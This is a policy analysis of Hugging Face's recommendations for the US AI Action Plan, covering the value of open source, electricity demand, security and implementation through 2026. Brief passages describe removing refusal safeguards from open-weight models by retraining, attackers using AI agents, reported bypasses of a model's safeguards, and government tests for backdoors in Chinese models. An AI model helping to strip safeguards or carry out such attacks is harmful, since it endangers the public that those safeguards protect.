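Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou considered something close to this in an appendix, where a single firm rewrites each program and sells it, and got a value of only $177 million. Whitacre thinks this is the more realistic comparison and concludes that companies would spend hardly any more without open source. But $177 million is less than a twentieth of the cost of writing the software once, so it probably leaves out much of the benefit. The main estimate is also uncertain. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) gives its range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, which would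 put the ratio from about 600 to more than 3,000.

All these figures concern ordinary software at the end of 2020, before ChatGPT. The same limitation applies to the submission's other two economic estimates, that an average country would lose 2.2% of GDP without open-source contributions and that open source added €65 billion to €95 billion to Europe's GDP in 2018. A company can usually run a free software library at very little cost, while a large AI model needs expensive chips for as long as anyone uses it. Few companies would train their own language model if open ones disappeared, because they could pay for access to a closed one.

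A Linux Foundation survey from November 2025, with 567 usable responses, is a better guide to what organisations themselves gain. Wladawsky-Berger reports that respondents put the benefits of using open-source software at 4.8 times the costs, and the benefits of contributing to it at 2.5 times. These are respondents' own estimates, and the survey's sponsors included an open-source foundation. The estimates also leave out benefits to everyone else, which are the main reason for public funding. Still, they suggest that open source is a good investment for organisations, though with a return far below 2,000-fold.

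For AI specifically, Hugging Face cited a survey in which 51% of companies using open-source AI tools reported a positive return on investment, compared with 41% of those not using them. The figures match those from IBM's (2024) commissioned survey of 2,413 technology decision-makers at companies in twelve countries. IBM, which sells open-source products, wrote only that open-source tools "may correlate to greater financial viability".

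Companies that use open-source tools may differ from those that don't in other ways, such as size. IBM found that larger companies were more likely to base most of their AI systems on open source, and large companies may do better with AI whatever tools they choose. Suppose that 60% of large companies and 30% of smaller ones earn a positive return, and that open source makes no difference. If large companies make up 70% of the users of open-source tools and 37% of non-users, then 51% of users and 41% of non-users will report a positive return, as in the survey.

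Hugging Face presented the result as evidence of "financial returns", but only 15% of respondents named measurable savings as their most important way of judging returns. More of them chose faster software development, faster innovation or time saved. The survey also left out companies with 100 or fewer employees, although Hugging Face cited it in a passage about helping smaller companies adopt AI.

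### Efficiency and electricity demand

Hugging Face took its projection of 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) for 2026 from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that forecasts energy use. The figure was near the top of the IEA's range. Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) reproduces the IEA's forecast, which included cryptocurrencies and ranged from 620 to 1,050 TWh, with a base case of just over 800. DatacenterDynamics' *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026* called 1,000 TWh a worst case. Hugging Face wrote that consumption "could" reach this level, but it did not mention the base case or that the forecast included cryptocurrencies.

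Actual growth has been much slower. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Growth at the same rate would bring them to about 570 TWh in 2026. The report's central projection was 950 TWh in 2030. By November 2026, the IEA expected roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The total that Hugging Face cited therefore still looks plausible, but about four years later than projected.

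Efficient models might not slow this growth. IEA analysts estimate that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet data centres built mainly for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If each task took a tenth of the energy, people must have asked for the equivalent of 15 times as much work.

The kind of work also changed, so they did not necessarily send 15 times as many requests. Generating a video or running an AI agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer. If 1% of requests change from short answers to tasks that need 1,000 times as much energy, the average energy per request rises to about 11 times what it was, which more than cancels a tenfold improvement in efficiency.

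The figures fit OpenAI's argument that cheaper AI leads to more use, but they don't prove it. Use might have grown quickly anyway, and consumption might have been even higher without the improvements in efficiency. The figures do show that very rapid improvement has not been enough to reduce total consumption. Shortages may be part of the reason. The IEA reports that a lack of grid connections, memory chips and other equipment is holding back new data centres. A company without enough electricity to meet demand will probably use any energy it saves to answer more requests.

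Hugging Face's advice to choose the smallest adequate model would also save less electricity than it might seem. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. An agency that moves its document sorting to a small model will save money, but the larger energy savings are in video, reasoning and agents. The proposal for federal efficiency measurements has better support, since the IEA also wants technology companies to disclose more about their energy use.

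### Openness and security

The organisation running the model does get the security benefits that Hugging Face claimed, such as private data and a stable version. Inspectors can also learn a lot from a fully open model. For OLMo 2 32B, Ai2 published copies of the model saved during its final stage of training, so researchers can see when a behaviour appeared.

Inspection has limits, though. OLMo 2's main training collection contains 3.9 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A person reading nonstop would need more than 20,000 years to read it, so inspectors have to search it with software and need some idea of what to look for. The weights are even harder to check. A programmer can often trace a flaw in open-source code to a particular line and fix it, but a fault in a model may be spread over millions of parameters. Decades of experience with open-source software therefore apply well to the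 programs around a model but less well to the model itself.

Many models on Hugging Face's platform also build on other models. One example is OlympicCoder. Hugging Face published its own training recipe and the solutions it trained on, but neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek published the full training data for the models Hugging Face used. OlympicCoder is therefore not "maximally open" by the submission's own standard. An inspector could learn from the list of components Hugging Face proposed that OlympicCoder contains Alibaba's Qwen, but could not use the list to search Qwen's training data for planted material.

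The risks of open weights fall mostly on everyone else. People who download a model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and its developer cannot make them install a safer version. This training doesn't require a large data centre. Ai2 designed all three sizes of OLMo 2 so that users could retrain them on a single machine, and Hugging Face trained the smaller OlympicCoder on a single machine with eight chips. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, accepts that open weights help research and developers with few resources, but warns that nobody can recall the weights and that their safeguards are easier to remove.

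By late 2026, attackers were using open models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that attacks with AI agents had risen markedly since September. Some attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models. Others used illicitly resold access to models, so keeping weights private does not prevent misuse either. But the owner of a closed model can cut off an account once it notices the abuse.

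The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. This finding supports Hugging Face's recommendation to extend established cybersecurity practice to AI. The finding is less reassuring for small companies and schools, which often have nobody whose job is to install updates and check for intruders. Restricting American open models would not help them much either, as long as attackers can download Chinese ones that are at least as good.

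## What the AI Action Plan adopted and what followed

The plan, titled *Winning the Race*, has three parts: speeding up the development and use of AI; building more data centres, power supply and chip factories; and getting other countries to adopt American AI while keeping advanced chips from rivals. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations. They have no legal force, as IAPP's *AI in every home* points out, but Trump issued three binding executive orders alongside the plan. These covered ideological bias in the AI that agencies buy, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI.

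### The section on open models

In AGORA's text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), officials gave three practical reasons for supporting open-source and open-weight models. Startups can use them without depending on one supplier, organisations can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics need access to a model's inner workings for rigorous experiments. Hugging Face had made similar arguments. Officials also said that American open models could become global standards in business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value". Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

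The administration left the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. Under Biden's order, open models had faced testing before release if their training took more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as for closed models, according to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*. None of the plan's recommendations on export controls mention model weights. This freedom to publish probably mattered more to Hugging Face than anything it had requested, although Meta and the AI Alliance, rather than Hugging Face, had argued against controls.

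The section recommends five actions, and the most unusual is a financial market for computing. A startup that needs thousands of chips usually has to sign a long contract with one of the largest cloud companies. Officials wanted to encourage trading in computing like that in oil or grain. A university group could buy two weeks of chip time at today's price on a spot market, or agree now on a price for next spring on a forward market. Either would spare the group a long commitment, but would do little for a laboratory that can't afford the market price.

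Officials wanted technology companies to contribute more computing, models, data and software to the NAIRR pilot, and wanted to lay the foundations for a lasting organisation to run NAIRR. They also called for a new national plan for AI research, and asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to bring people together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses.

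Only this last action is specifically about open models, since the others would also help people who build or study closed ones. Officials recognised that researchers often need a model's training data, but they proposed nothing to make developers publish it. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) noted that they did not encourage agencies to use open models either. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, had earlier argued that government purchasing could give open-source technology the market it lacked.

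### How the plan compares with Hugging Face's requests

Of Hugging Face's sixteen recommendations, the administration adopted five in substance and six in part, and the other five are absent from the plan. Some could be classified differently, because requests to "support" or "encourage" something are easy to satisfy.

| Hugging Face's request | Closest match in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Implement and expand NAIRR | More resources from companies, a lasting operations body | Adopted |
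| Bigger role for NIST in convening experts | NIST consortium and national standards by sector | Adopted |
| Share AI expertise across agencies | Council of chief AI officers, staff exchanges | Adopted |
| Help organisations evaluate AI systems | NIST guidance and resources for agencies | Adopted |
| Extend cybersecurity practice to AI | Threat-sharing centre, updated response playbooks | Adopted |
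| More data for open developers | Scientific datasets, access to federal data | Partly adopted |
| Systems for particular sectors | Centres where organisations try out AI tools | Partly adopted |
| Better public data for evaluation | Research on how to measure AI | Partly adopted |
| Evaluations that reflect varied uses | Test sites for farming, transport and healthcare | Partly adopted |
| Government capacity to build its own systems | Freedom for agencies to customize models they buy | Partly adopted |
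| Joint evaluations that favour open tools | Joint evaluations, with no preference for open tools | Partly adopted |
| Public computing reserved for open source | None | Absent |
| Research on efficient models | None | Absent |
| Standards for measuring efficiency | None | Absent |
| Use of the most efficient adequate tool | None | Absent |
| Documentation for security-sensitive uses | None | Absent |

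The administration's data proposals were mostly aimed at scientists. Researchers applying for new grants would get credit for releasing valuable datasets from earlier federal projects. Federally funded researchers would also have to disclose the datasets that AI models used in their work, unless the data was proprietary or sensitive. Officials also proposed providing controlled access to restricted federal data through secure computing systems, which resemble Hugging Face's data trusts.

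Credit in grant reviews gives scientists a reason to publish data, but it doesn't motivate publishers or manufacturers that never apply for grants. The tax incentives Hugging Face proposed could have reached those companies, but the plan has no equivalent. Scientific measurements are also a poor substitute for the books and news archives that developers of closed models license.

Hugging Face's proposals on efficiency fared worst. Like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, officials treated electricity almost entirely as a matter of supply. They wanted to keep existing power plants open, connect new ones faster and get more out of transmission lines. They suggested that large users could use less electricity when the grid is under strain, but did not ask anyone to develop or choose models that need less power.

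The administration kept NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which many commenting organisations had supported, but told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Hugging Face had cited the framework's guidance on resource use as a basis for choosing efficient tools. That guidance could survive the edits, since it can be justified by lower electricity bills without mentioning the climate. The framework is voluntary, so the changes affect only what NIST advises.

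The administration agreed with Hugging Face that agencies should test AI systems for their own purposes, and it wanted them to compare methods with researchers at least twice a year. It also asked for tests that Hugging Face had not discussed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, was to examine American models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Chinese models for hidden backdoors and Communist Party talking points.

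These tests reflect a deeper disagreement about what open models are for. Hugging Face wanted more hospitals, universities and small companies to take part in AI, and a Chinese model such as Qwen can help them as much as an American one. The administration wanted the world to build on models "founded on American values", so by its standard a startup that chooses Qwen is a loss for the United States.

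### Why a match does not show influence

Many others asked for the same things as Hugging Face. Stanford HAI (2025) and two other Stanford centres put open innovation first among their four priorities, and the AI Alliance asked the government to formalise NAIRR. The NAIRR pilot had been running since January 2024, so officials could have decided to continue it regardless of the comments.

Anthropic wrote on the day of the plan's release that many of the recommendations "reflect" its response. It pointed to faster permits for data centres and power, easier government purchasing, and tests for national security risks. It also welcomed the continuation of NAIRR. But Anthropic was disappointed that the plan did not do more to make developers report their safety tests, and it objected to the administration's recent decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China. Like the table for Hugging Face,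 Anthropic's list shows only that the company and the administration agreed on these points.

Officials did not propose an Energy Star rating for models, tax incentives for public data or a reserved share of public computing for open-source projects. If they had, Hugging Face would have a stronger claim to some credit, because these requests were less common. Its submission may still have added weight to arguments that many others made.

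Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright, according to IAPP, but the plan does not mention it. Trump did address copyright in his speech announcing the plan, and sided with those who thought strict enforcement would hold back innovation.

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, compared the comments with the plan more systematically. They used word counts and topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and analysed groups such as individuals, academics and private companies separately. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect their lives, while the other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan's topics were closest to the private sector's: security, policy and development.

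This method identifies the topics people wrote about, but not their positions on them. Meta's argument against export controls on open models and Anthropic's request for controls on certain weights use much of the same vocabulary, so a topic model could group them together. Treating the private sector as one group also hides such disagreements. Officials could therefore have rejected what a particular company wanted even though the plan was found to reflect companies' concerns. The finding also does not show that the comments caused the resemblance.

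### What agencies carried out

By August 27, 2026, agencies had completed seven of the 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54, according to the Wilson Center. Work on nine was in progress, and the public record was not enough to assess the other 33. Most of the evidence was guidance, calls for proposals and new programmes. The Wilson Center found much less evidence of money spent, infrastructure in operation or better government purchasing.

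NAIRR has made clear progress. Six weeks after the plan came out, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads NAIRR, called for proposals to run an operations centre (*Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, 2025). In September 2026 NSF announced a five-year, $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The two centres will build a single website for finding and requesting resources, train users, and turn suitable parts of the pilot into a long-term service.

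The award pays for coordination more than computing. It comes to $7 million a year, enough to buy only about 300 Nvidia H100 chips at the price implied by Anthropic's submission. The computing comes from other sources, including 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors by the Wilson Center's count. The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, but the new centre's capacity will depend on what these sources provide.

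NSF has also announced $100 million for regional hubs that will give researchers and students more access to computing and data, and $83 million for data infrastructure. The government has not created the spot or forward market for computing. In August 2026, Nvidia and six financial institutions signed preliminary agreements to set up private platforms for financing computing infrastructure. These platforms could make more computing available but would not necessarily let a university buy two weeks of it.

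In August 2025, the federal National Science Foundation (NSF) committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a project in which Ai2, the developer of OLMo 2, builds fully open models for scientific research. The plan probably did not prompt NSF's funding, because NSF announced it only three weeks after the plan was released, and grants of that size take much longer to review.

### Open-weight releases and Chinese models

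In June 2026 Trump ordered a system of voluntary government tests for powerful models before release. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the guidelines officials presented to companies on August 4 exempt American open-weight models. The guidelines cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. The government might still review open-weight models later if their capabilities improve sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

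The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds alone, since testing before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterward. Officials may have thought American open models were not yet capable enough to need testing, or they may not have wanted to slow developers who compete with China.

In June 2026, the administration also temporarily restricted foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards, according to the Wilson Center. Such a restriction would not have worked on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

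Officials have been less welcoming to Chinese open models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts many of these laboratories' models, might have had to remove them. By July 2026 officials were discussing security warnings and limits on government purchases, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them.

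Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department had still not listed the developers by mid-October. CAISI had published evaluations of Chinese models including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with the UK AI Security Institute on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. The Wilson Center could not tell from public records whether agencies used the results when deciding what to buy.

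### Hugging Face's position since March 2025

Hugging Face made stronger demands in May 2025, before the administration finished the Action Plan. OSTP was also preparing a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan and had asked for comments on what the government should fund over the next three to five years. In *Response to the 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, Hugging Face compared open models, computing and data to roads and electricity. It argued that companies invest too little in areas such as public health and climate adaptation, where the benefits to society are large but profits small.

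In March the company had asked the government to expand the NAIRR pilot, but now it wanted a permanent, publicly funded computing system. It was also more specific about documentation, which it said should record the models a system was built from, the origin of its data and the resources it used. It added requests for research on alternatives to the transformer and for long-term studies of AI's effects on jobs. The operations centre that NSF later funded makes NAIRR more permanent, but falls well short of what Hugging Face described.

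The company's rhetoric changed more after the Action Plan came out. About a week later, in a VentureBeat article, *Why open-source AI became an American national priority*, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, welcomed the plan's section on open models. He described open source as a key strategy for winning the AI race against China, a race the March submission had not mentioned, and urged the American AI community to drop the "open is not safe" narrative. His argument was much closer to Meta's than to the one in his company's submission.

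Hugging Face's submissions to the government did not change in the same way. In March 2026 the company advised the Energy Department on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, and again emphasised that open infrastructure lets institutions of all sizes take part. Its list of policy filings also includes a February 2026 response on the security of AI agents, as well as earlier responses to government questions about copyright, in November 2023, and openly available weights, in March 2024. Lack of earlier involvement therefore does not explain why the Action Plan submission addressed neither copyright nor openly available weights.

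Delangue argued in a July 2026 interview with Theo Jaffee and Sofia Puccini, *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI*, that the AI industry needs competition, not consolidation. Hugging Face agreed to sell itself to Nvidia less than two months later.
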